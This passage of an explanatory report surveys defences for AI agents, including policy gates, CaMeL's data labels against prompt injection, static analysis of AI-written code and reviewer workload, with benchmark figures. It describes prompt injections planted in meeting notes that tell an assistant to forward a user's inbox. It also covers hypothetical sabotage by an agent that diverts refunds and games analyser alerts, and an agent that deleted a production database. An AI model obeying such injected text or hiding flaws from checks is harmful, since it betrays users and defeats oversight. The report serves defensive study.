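| Stochastic | Vague rule, soft enforcement | A model reviews conversations for unfair treatment |
| "Pretty Please" | Precise rule, but only a prompt enforces it | The refund deadline appears only in the agent's instructions |
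| Semi-stochastic | A model works in small steps that software checks and repeats if necessary | A model answers narrow questions about the photo of a damaged item, and code checks its answers against the order |

The refund deadline appears twice because its region depends on the mechanism the shop chooses as well as on the sentence. Baracaldo mainly criticizes the "Pretty Please" region, and she blames this kind of enforcement for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In tests by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, which is still far too high for a bank.

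She advises using hard enforcement wherever the definition allows it. For the remaining sentences, some designers combine the two kinds. *Sapien* (2026) describes a language for rules about the order of tool calls, in which a rule can pass a question of judgement to a narrowly limited language model. The system in *Think Before You Act* uses code to check facts in the tool records and a learned model for questions about the conversation. In the GPT-4.1 airline test, the learned model alone raised success from 50% to 57%, code alone reached 68%, and both together reached 72%. The test had 50 tasks, so the last difference is only two tasks and gives little evidence of what the learned model added to the code.

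A company can also rewrite a vague sentence so that a program can check it. The shop might replace "treat every customer fairly" with "offer the same voucher for every late delivery". The new rule is easy to enforce, but it's a different policy, and an agent could follow it while being unfair in every other respect.

### Reviewing a draft once

If a language model drafts the rules, its misreadings of the policy affect what the agent may do, so the oversight still depends on AI. The usual reply is that people can review the draft once, and the rules then run unchanged. A few dozen rules are far easier to read than a month of agent activity. The strength of this reply depends on how many mistakes the drafts contain and whether reviewers can find them.

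In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, draft rules five times from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, using only conditions from a list that people had prepared. Conventional software then repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 draft airline rules and 13% of the 53 retail ones because they could not work as written. After the researchers merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in too few drafts, 10 airline and 5 retail rules remained.

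The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that look up a customer's identity. This defect would have shut down the whole retail service. A program can find it by comparing the rule with a table of which tools satisfy which condition. Larger models make such mistakes too. One frontier model drafted a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

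Other faulty rules are well formed but misstate the policy. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught this by applying the rule to earlier runs that had no safeguards. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

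A replay like this can show that a rule blocks too much, but not that a rule is missing. With the drafted rules in place, the share of changes that broke the retail policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. More than half of the remaining violations were of two clauses that the model had never turned into rules. In the airline tasks, the violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, much as it did with the hand-written gates. Retail success stayed about the same.

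To find missing rules, someone has to compare the draft rules with the written policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), another version of the paper on FORGE, recommends checking that every relevant requirement has at least one rule and that every rule is justified by a requirement.

Even a careful comparison of the code with the policy can be inconclusive. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes that the agent has just listed. If it does, the agent without safeguards broke the policy in 36.8% of its changes. If each change needs its own "yes", the figure is 66.3%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can directly check whether a formal policy matches its source, because natural language is ambiguous. Someone with authority over the policy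 has to choose a reading, and an engineer who reviews the code may not have that authority.

The reply also depends on the rules staying fixed. Progent, another system for restricting agents, can have a model write new rules for each user request, which leaves no time for a person to review them. Yu and colleagues compared it with their fixed rules on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with the fixed rules. Most of Progent's failures came when the user asked to pay a bill without naming the recipient, which left the model no basis for restricting who got the money. The fixed rules allowed payments only to recipients whom the customer had named or paid before, which also blocked a legitimate bill payment to a new recipient. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed rules, since Yu and colleagues wrote the banking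 policy themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

Reviewing the draft can't fix what the policy leaves out. In a sample of 101 incorrect changes by airline and telecom agents, *Think Before You Act* found that 42 passed every question drawn from the policy, because those questions covered the company's rules and not the customer's request. Similarly, nothing in the five sentences forbids the shop's agent to refund an eligible order that the customer wanted to keep.

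## CaMeL: deciding by where data came from

Yu and colleagues' banking rule was based on where a payment's recipient details came from, not on whether the payment looked suspicious. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that extends this idea to every piece of data an agent handles.

### Why filtering for bad text is a weak defence

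In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The language model receives this text in the same input as the user's request and may follow the attacker's instructions as if the user had given them.

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter for removing such instructions fails by security standards even if it catches 99% of attacks, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. At that rate, someone who sends a thousand varied emails would get about ten through.

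Filters do much worse than that against attackers who know how they work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of twelve defences that included filters, special prompts and extra training. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

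Filters also remove text that the agent needs, since web pages and emails contain many legitimate instructions, such as "please log in first". *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow some of these instructions. An agent on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence and none with a filter from the company ProtectAI. A more permissive filter, PromptGuard2, didn't reduce completion when there was no attack, but it only lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 27%.

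These filters are trained classifiers, but a list of forbidden phrases would have the same problem. "Send the file to this address" is harmless when it comes from the user and dangerous when it comes from a stranger, even though the wording is the same.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the agent's work between two language models. The planner (CaMeL's "privileged" model) sees the user's request but no untrusted data. The reader (the "quarantined" model) sees untrusted data but can't call tools. CaMeL adds a conventional interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line. A request goes through these steps:

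1. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable, along with a label that records where the result came from and who may read it.
3. If the program needs a detail from a piece of text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which returns a value of the requested type, such as an email address.
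4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the policy for that tool. It can make the call, refuse it or ask the user.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give a simple mathematical version of the labels. Each label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A value that the program computes from x and y gets all the marks of both:

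label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

A tool accepts an argument only if the policy permits every mark in the argument's label. Computing with a value never removes a mark, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted.

Security researchers call this information-flow control and have worked on it since the 1970s. It partly works around Schneider's limit on secrecy policies. A monitor can't tell whether the salary file affected an agent's email, but it can enforce a stricter policy that blocks any email the file might have affected. This policy also blocks emails that the file didn't affect.

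### Sending the notes to Bob

Suppose the user writes "Send the notes from the last meeting to Bob", and Bob's address is in the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes has added two sentences. One tells any AI assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, and the other gives the stranger's address as Bob's new one. The planner, which hasn't seen the notes, writes:

```
notes = get_last_meeting_notes()
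address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(recipient=address, body=notes)
```

The policy lets the agent read notes freely. The agent may send an email without asking only if the recipient is allowed to read the contents and the recipient's address comes from the user or the user's contacts.

| Step | Where the data came from | Who may read it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
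| The request | The user (trusted) | The user | The planner writes the program |
| `notes` | A shared file (untrusted) | People at the meeting | Allow |
| `address` | The same file, through the reader (untrusted) | People at the meeting | Allow, because the reader can't call tools |
| `send_email` | Recipient and body both from the file (untrusted) | People at the meeting | Stop and ask the user |

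The instruction to forward the inbox has no effect because the planner never receives it and the reader has no tool for sending email. But the reader does return the false address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the notes to the stranger, a flaw he credits the CaMeL paper with finding. CaMeL's interpreter stops because the label on the address shows that it came from the notes.

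The interpreter hasn't detected an attack, though. Bob's real address would have had the same label if it had come from the notes, so the user would have got the same question, as a false positive. If the planner had looked Bob up in the user's contacts instead, the email would have gone to him without a question to the user. The hostile sentences would still have been in it, and Bob's own agent would have had to deal with them.

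### What the checks cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 2.73 times as many output tokens (the pieces it writes). None of the attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded.

Garby and colleagues report that the benchmark counted two successful attacks. In one, the user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed, a case the threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

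Other groups have since tested CaMeL and similar systems. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compared the policy of FIDES, a Microsoft system, with a more precise provenance policy, using FORGE to apply both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

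| Test | System | Tasks completed | Comparison | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3 | CaMeL | 77% | 84% undefended | None within the threat model |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL | 37.5% | 66.7% with label checks off | 0 of 231 |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 75% | None | 2 of 432 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | FIDES's policy in FORGE | 33.2% | 83.7% without FORGE | 0.6% |
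| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Provenance policy in FORGE | 62.5% | 83.7% without FORGE | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 53.3% undefended | 0% |

The published 77% is closer to the score Garby and colleagues got with the label checks off than with them on. The models and tasks were different, and with only 16 tasks the margins of error are about 25 points either way. But Garby and colleagues also cite a test by the designers of TypeGuard, a rival system, in which CaMeL completed only 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The scores may differ partly because of how testers treat a failed check. In normal use CaMeL can then ask the user, but a benchmark has no user, so the score depends on whether the testers count a blocked call as a failure.

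The reruns also suggest that most of the protection came from planning before reading. Across two models, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the label checks off. In two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed tools that the user's task gave the planner no reason to include. With the checks on, none of 588 attack runs succeeded. On these tasks, the labels stopped a handful of attacks but kept the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do. A real attacker would probably concentrate on the remaining third of combinations, where the planned tools are enough to do harm, so the labels may be more useful in practice than they were in these runs.

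Randori avoids much of the loss in performance through endorsement, which lets the planner mark a particular use of untrusted data as acceptable before seeing the data. Without endorsement, its score with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Both successful attacks against Randori involved a payment file, as in CaMeL's own evaluation. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment the file specified, the planner had endorsed this, and the attacker had changed the file.

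FIDES reduces the drawback in another way, by letting the model plan step by step while hiding untrusted tool results in variables, so that the model's context stays trusted. When the next step depends on a hidden text, a quarantined model can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room to pass on an instruction. Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With those policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1.

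The low score for FIDES's policy in the FORGE test is therefore not a fair measure of FIDES itself. The test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which probably lacked the hidden variables. Once that agent had read anything untrusted, the policy blocked every consequential action. The provenance policy instead checked where each argument came from, and under it the agent completed almost twice as many tasks with about the same protection.

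All of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that made the twelve earlier defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes security tools for agents, wrote an attack aimed at Progent. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. But the agent ran on a small model, the attack may have been weak, and Progent doesn't track where data came from, so the result provides little evidence about CaMeL.

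### Tasks that the planner can't foresee

CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn has a different cause from its low banking score. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data turn out to be. If S(d) is the set of solutions when the data are d, and D contains every possible state of the data, this means:

the intersection of S(d) over all d in D is not empty

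"Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" fails this test, because nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it has read the list. A CaMeL program can contain branches, but only for situations that the planner anticipated. According to Li and colleagues, 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, whereas all 60 of AgentDyn's do. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four main models tested, all from 2024 or 2025. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that did nothing would get the same score.

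Three of AgentDyn's designers also built DRIFT, a competing system that can revise its plan. DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks on GPT-4o and let through 0.8% of attacks, so it too made the agent much less useful.

Planning in advance is hard for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the screen keeps changing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write out branches for the different screens the agent might meet. Larger models retained up to 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can use misleading visual cues, such as a fake button, to steer the agent into a harmful branch the plan already contains.

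*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a newer system, COBRA, which completed 36.8% of 361 tasks with up to five attempts at each. On 86 tasks that both benchmarks share, it completed 41.9%, compared with 25.6% for the earlier system. Planning in advance therefore limits performance less than it did, although COBRA still fails at most of the tasks.

### What the guarantee covers

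CaMeL's guarantee holds if every tool call passes through the interpreter, the interpreter and the labels are correct, and the policies match what the user wants. Untrusted text then can't add a tool call to the program, and a value that comes from untrusted text can't reach an argument where the policy forbids it. The text can still influence which planned branch the program takes and the content of the values that the policy allows.

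CaMeL's security depends on its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. For example, a variable can reveal a secret by staying unchanged when the program skips a branch, and CaMeL doesn't label that case. CaMeL can also treat an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a longer piece of text. CaMeL's designers acknowledge leaks of this general kind.

LLMbda, the programming language in which Garby and colleagues built Randori, comes with a proof that rules out such gaps. The proof establishes noninterference, which means that if two sets of inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the results the observer can see have the same probabilities in both cases. The theorem doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. It holds for every program in the language that doesn't use endorsement, and a weaker version holds for those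 that do. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

Even a perfect interpreter would leave several kinds of harm untouched.

- **False statements in permitted data.** If the attacker changes a sales figure in the notes and the user asks for a summary, the summary will contain the false figure. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only affect text. The payment file is worse, because there the user has asked the agent to act on whatever the text says.
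- **A harmful request from the user.** CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If an employee asks the agent to email a customer list to a private address, the address comes from the user and passes the check on recipients. Only a label that restricts who may read the list would stop the email. The same trust causes trouble when an honest user pastes a stranger's text into the request.
- **A bad plan.** The planner may misread a request to archive the notes and write a program that deletes them. Nothing untrusted has influenced the program, so the labels raise no objection.

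### Approval fatigue

The guarantee also depends on what users do when CaMeL asks for permission. Willison quotes the paper's warning about "user fatigue", in which people who get constant requests for approval start saying yes to everything. In the meeting example, the user has just asked the agent to email Bob, and CaMeL asks whether to send the email to a plausible-looking address for him. Many people would say yes, and the attack would succeed.

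*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that approval assumes the user understands what the action will do, which is a lot to expect when the request shows a shell command. The benchmarks can't measure this problem because they have no human users.

Better policies would reduce the number of questions, but Adam and colleagues note that systems of this kind need a hand-written specification for each external tool, and that these are laborious to write and hard to keep up to date. A missing label can be as harmful as a missing rule. In one version of FIDES, for example, data without a label counts as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Endorsement replaces some of the questions with decisions by the planner, so a language model again decides when to relax the protection.

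### Manipulation from outside and misbehaviour by the model

CaMeL protects against attacks hidden in other people's text much better than it protects against harm that comes from the agent itself. Costa and colleagues state the underlying assumption for FIDES, which is that the user and the language model are trusted and the attacker controls only some of the data that tools return. They add that models also make mistakes when all the data is trusted, and that these mistakes can be just as harmful.

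The labels record where data came from, and the planner counts as a trusted source. If the planner tried to leak the meeting notes, it could write a stranger's address directly into the program. A check that blocks only addresses from untrusted sources would let that address through.

Restrictions on who may read the data would still help, because they apply no matter who chose the address. If only people at the meeting may read the notes, the interpreter stops the email to the stranger. Garby and colleagues prove more generally for LLMbda that, without endorsement, even a program from a fully compromised planner has to obey the policies built into the tools. The labels can therefore limit a misbehaving model when the harm is moving secret data to the wrong place.

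Many harms don't involve moving data. When the folder agent deletes the only copy of a thesis, every value in the tool call may come from the user's request and the user's disk. The same is true of a refund the customer didn't want. Preventing these harms takes a rule about the action itself.

CaMeL offers one other chance to catch a bad plan. The planner writes the whole program before the first tool call, so a person or another program could examine it before it runs. Garby and colleagues suggest an automatic check of this kind for the programs that Randori's planner writes, particularly to catch careless endorsements, but leave it to future work.

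## Static analysis of code written by AI

CaMeL's plans are short programs, and software engineers have long used static analysis to check programs without running them. A static analyser reads the code and produces alerts, each identifying a line and the rule it seems to break. Static analysers examine an agent's program much more thoroughly than AgentSpec's search for dangerous commands does, and many companies already run them on code from human programmers.

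### Patterns, types and tainted data

The simplest analysers match patterns. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human and AI code using Semgrep, which matches patterns directly against source code in more than 30 languages. A typical rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Matching is fast, but it doesn't take into account why the code is there.

A type checker works out what kind of value each part of the program handles, such as a number or a piece of text, and reports operations that don't suit that kind. If a refund function expects an amount and the agent's code passes it a customer's name, the checker reports the mistake before the code runs. It won't report an amount that is too large, because that is still a number.

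Taint analysis follows data from an untrusted source to a dangerous use. Suppose an agent writes this code for a shop's website:

```
1  name = request.args["name"]
2  shop = "Leeds"
3  query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE shop = '" + shop + "'"
4  query = query + " AND customer = '" + name + "'"
5  rows = db.execute(query)
6  show(rows)
```

The analyser marks `name` as tainted in line 1 because its list of sources includes text that visitors type. Lines 2 and 3 use only text that the programmer wrote, so `shop` and `query` are clean. Line 4 adds `name` to `query`, which makes `query` tainted too. In line 5 the tainted query reaches `db.execute`, which is on the analyser's list of dangerous uses, so the analyser raises an alert.

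A visitor can enter a name that includes a quotation mark followed by extra conditions and get other customers' orders. The usual fix is to leave a placeholder in the query and send the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command.

CaMeL's labels spread from value to value in the same way, but CaMeL follows the data in only one run. Taint analysis considers all the paths it can find through the program, including branches that hardly ever run. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, does this by turning the code into a database that includes a data-flow graph, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes. A separate query for each type of flaw then searches the database for matching code.

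Somebody has to write the analyser's lists of sources and dangerous uses. If the visitor's name arrives through a function that isn't on the list of sources, the analyser misses the flaw. If the code accepts only the names of existing customers, the query may be harmless, but an analyser that doesn't recognise the check will still raise an alert. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fixed lists caused both kinds of error even in a mature analyser.

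### Rice's theorem and soundness

Better lists would reduce these errors, but no analyser can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No analyser can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, and some of these are easy to answer, such as whether the word `eval` appears.

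The folder agent from earlier shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an analyser could always determine whether a program would ever delete the thesis. Take any program Q that leaves the files alone, and build a new program from it:

```
run Q
delete thesis-old.docx
```

The new program deletes the thesis only if Q finishes. The analyser could therefore tell whether any such Q finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general.

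It follows that an analyser that always halts must, for some programs, miss a violation, raise a false alarm or answer "unknown". Its designers can choose which of these it does. An analyser is sound for a rule if it never passes a program that can break the rule:

if program p can break the rule, the analyser does not pass p

An analyser that rejects every program is sound, so the difficulty is in being sound while still passing most harmless programs. Some languages have type checkers that are sound for type errors, and programmers put up with the occasional rejection of a harmless program. Semgrep and CodeQL aren't sound for security flaws in general. Their designers accept some misses to keep the number of alerts manageable, so a report without alerts only means that no rule matched.

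People have to measure how well static analysers do on the code that AI models write, because Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often an analyser will be wrong in practice. The programs that cause errors might be rare, or the code might be in a restricted language that is easier to analyse, like FORGE's variant of Datalog.

### How many flaws the tools find

Research on static analysis of AI-written code began with early coding assistants. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions across 89 scenarios. Many later studies only counted alerts. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,696 public Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files that their authors had attributed to AI tools, and 46.4% had at least one finding. Not every finding is a security flaw, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) puts the share of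 files with a recognised type of security weakness at 12.1%. Neither figure shows how many flaws CodeQL missed.

Testing static analysis tools requires a judgment of the code that doesn't depend on them. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had trained reviewers label 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o. The reviewers labeled 39% vulnerable. Lunghi and colleagues used three open-weight models and three sets of Python tasks. Depending on the set, they judged the working programs with security tests (SecEvalPlus), attacks on the running application (BaxBench) or a language model (RiskyPy). For *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used the constraint checker Z3 to find inputs that would trigger a flaw, then ran six standard tools on 90 C and Python programs with such flaws.

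| Test | Tools | Flawed programs that the tools flagged | Flagged programs that were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench (two models) | Semgrep and Bandit | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 80–94% | 48–61% |
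| Blain and Noiseux | Six tools | 2% | Not applicable |

Bandit is a pattern-based analyser for Python. The BaxBench row leaves out the smallest model, which produced only 12 working applications.

The share of flaws that analysers find ranges from 2% to 94%, mostly because the tests contain different flaws. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which an analyser had already flagged a model's solution, so its high figures are to be expected. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus don't correspond to any pattern in the code. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that analysers are good at finding dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves nothing for a rule to match. For example, a shop's website may show an order to anyone who types its number because the code lacks a line that confirms who is asking.

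The 2% figure deserves more caution. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, the analyser that supplied the correct answers. Many of the flaws are calculations of how much memory to reserve, where a huge input makes the result wrap round to a small number. Z3 finds such an input but doesn't show that an attacker could supply it in a real program. The example formula also assumes 32-bit numbers, and on most modern computers the result of the same multiplication can be larger before it wraps round. The test is good evidence only that the six tools rarely look for this kind of flaw.

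The best single estimate is probably Firouzi and Ghafari's, because people labelled the code and a second reviewer closely agreed with the first. But the reviewers looked for only one type of flaw in each sample, so some of the "secure" code may have had others. Both tools flagged the same 30% of the vulnerable samples, so at least one of them flagged about 58%, only slightly more than Semgrep alone. *SecDrift* (2026) found even more overlap, with Bandit and Semgrep both flagging 363 of 515 samples and Bandit alone flagging the other 152.

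### What false alarms cost

A flag is informative only if flagged programs are flawed more often than programs in general. CodeQL's flags were informative in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, where 67% of flagged samples were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all samples. Flags on the applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote in BaxBench were not informative, since attackers could exploit 39% of the flagged applications and 41% of all its working applications.

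Much of the trouble came from one Semgrep rule, which flags applications set to accept connections from other machines. BaxBench requires this setting so that its tests can reach each application. The rule is reasonable for a program that should stay private, but an analyser has no information about the program's purpose.

False alarms also make up a larger share of alerts when flaws are rare. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that Semgrep flagged about 32% of the secure samples. If only 5% of a company's code were vulnerable and Semgrep flagged the same proportions of secure and vulnerable code, about one alert in twelve would be correct, and programmers would soon stop reading the alerts. Ordinary code would probably trigger fewer alerts, since every task in the test involved a risky operation.

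Some designers now use a language model to sort the alerts. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh et al., 2025) gives the model the surrounding code and the path the data took. The best models scored about 0.91 on OWASP, a standard set of test programs, on a scale where 1 means no missed flaws and no false alarms. Using a language model makes the check mixed, in the sense defined earlier, and the model can dismiss a correct alert.

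### Showing the alerts to the model

Another option is to send the alerts back to the model that wrote the code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each new line, removed any line that triggered an alert, and let the model continue with the alert in its prompt. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code, with no analyser, raised the share almost as much, to 63.5%. Neither of the two older Qwen2.5 models improved significantly.

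The models also followed bad advice. In BaxBench, they removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Attacks on these applications then failed because the applications were unreachable, rather than because the code was secure.

More worryingly for oversight, programs lost their alerts without becoming secure. On RiskyPy, methods that used an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the share that were working and secure rose significantly in only 2. A language model judged security, and two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a company that lets its agents revise code until Semgrep raises no alerts can't treat the lack of alerts as independent evidence of safety. It could keep a separate set of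 rules for the final check and hide them from the agents, though Lunghi and colleagues found that Bandit and Semgrep share many of their most common rules.

### Careless code and deliberately harmful code

All of these studies concern flaws that models introduced by accident while trying to do the task. The flaws were usually ones that human programmers also introduce. Static analysers are suited to finding them because their rules describe known kinds of mistake.

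A program can have none of the flaws that static analysis usually looks for and still do the wrong thing. Suppose an agent writes a shop's refund program so that one refund in a thousand goes to a different account. The account number is written into the program, so the analyser has no untrusted data to trace. Every value has the right type, and the program uses the correct payment function. A standard set of rules would raise no alert. It would also raise none if the agent misread the database and wrote a program that pays the wrong customer by accident. To catch either error, an analyser would need a specification of who should get each refund, which is also the starting point for proving code correct.

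An agent that wanted to hide a flaw could first run Semgrep, which has a free version, and rewrite the code until the alerts disappeared. The models tested by Lunghi and colleagues sometimes removed the alerts without fixing the code, even though they were not trying to hide flaws. Detection rates for careless code are therefore probably too optimistic for sabotage, but none of these studies measured by how much.

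A sound analysis of a narrow rule is more reliable. A company could reject any program unless the analyser establishes that it never opens a network connection. The agent's intentions would then make no difference, provided the analyser is sound for the language. To be sound, it would have to reject features such as `eval`, which let a program create new code while it runs. Many harmless programs would also be rejected. This is less of a problem for an agent than for a person, because the agent can quickly write another version, but BaxBench shows that the new version may no longer do its job. The refund program would still pass, because it needs the network for legitimate payments and the company would have to make an exception for it.

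### What automation did to reviewers' workload

Static analysis leaves flaws that no rule describes to human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and merging it adds the changes to the main code.

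The company reached the goal after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
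| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The automated reviewers were AI-based bots, not static analysers, so the study doesn't measure how much work conventional software saved. After the bots took over the first reading, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. On the study's figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automation therefore let the company merge more code with about the same amount of careful reading per person, rather than giving reviewers more time for difficult changes.

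Careful code review was also still slow. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy with bug fixes after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and a hidden flaw like the one in the refund program might not show up in them for years. The evidence also comes from only one company, one with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

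*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a formal human review. The rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

### AI review as a complement

If people can't read all the code and static analysers find only known mistakes, AI review could cover some of what they miss. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) presented the AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its internal pull requests, and argued that such a reviewer should complement static analysis instead of repeating its work.

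There is some evidence that static analysers and AI models find different flaws. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of flawed programs that the models themselves had written. The models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable, including many that the six standard tools had missed. However, the models had been asked to look for security flaws, and the test included no secure programs, so it could not measure false alarms. These can be a serious problem. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three models on a local server as replacements for static analysers, and a substantial share of their detections were wrong.

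OpenAI's designers deliberately accepted more missed flaws in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the talk, express the value of a comment roughly like this:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The same calculation applies to an alert from Semgrep. AI comments can take a long time to check because they may concern how the whole program works. Trębacz described spending an hour on a comment she had thought was wrong before discovering it was right. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid, so AI review also creates work.

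In late 2025, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. But the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, and neither figure would reflect flaws that the model can't recognise. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly measure whether the model learns to get past its own review.

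A static analyser is worth keeping even where a language model finds more flaws, because it probably catches some that the model misses. A comment claiming that a line is safe doesn't affect its analysis, although many analysers let programmers switch off an alert with a special comment. A company that relies on the alerts has to prevent its agents from adding such comments.

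## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written mathematics and code

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than mathematicians could check quickly. For many of the results, the company also supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Checking a proof is easier than static analysis, where the software must determine whether a program is safe without being given a proof, and often gets this wrong. A proof checker only confirms that each step of the supplied proof follows, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether the model that produced it is trusted.

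### The 722 manuscripts

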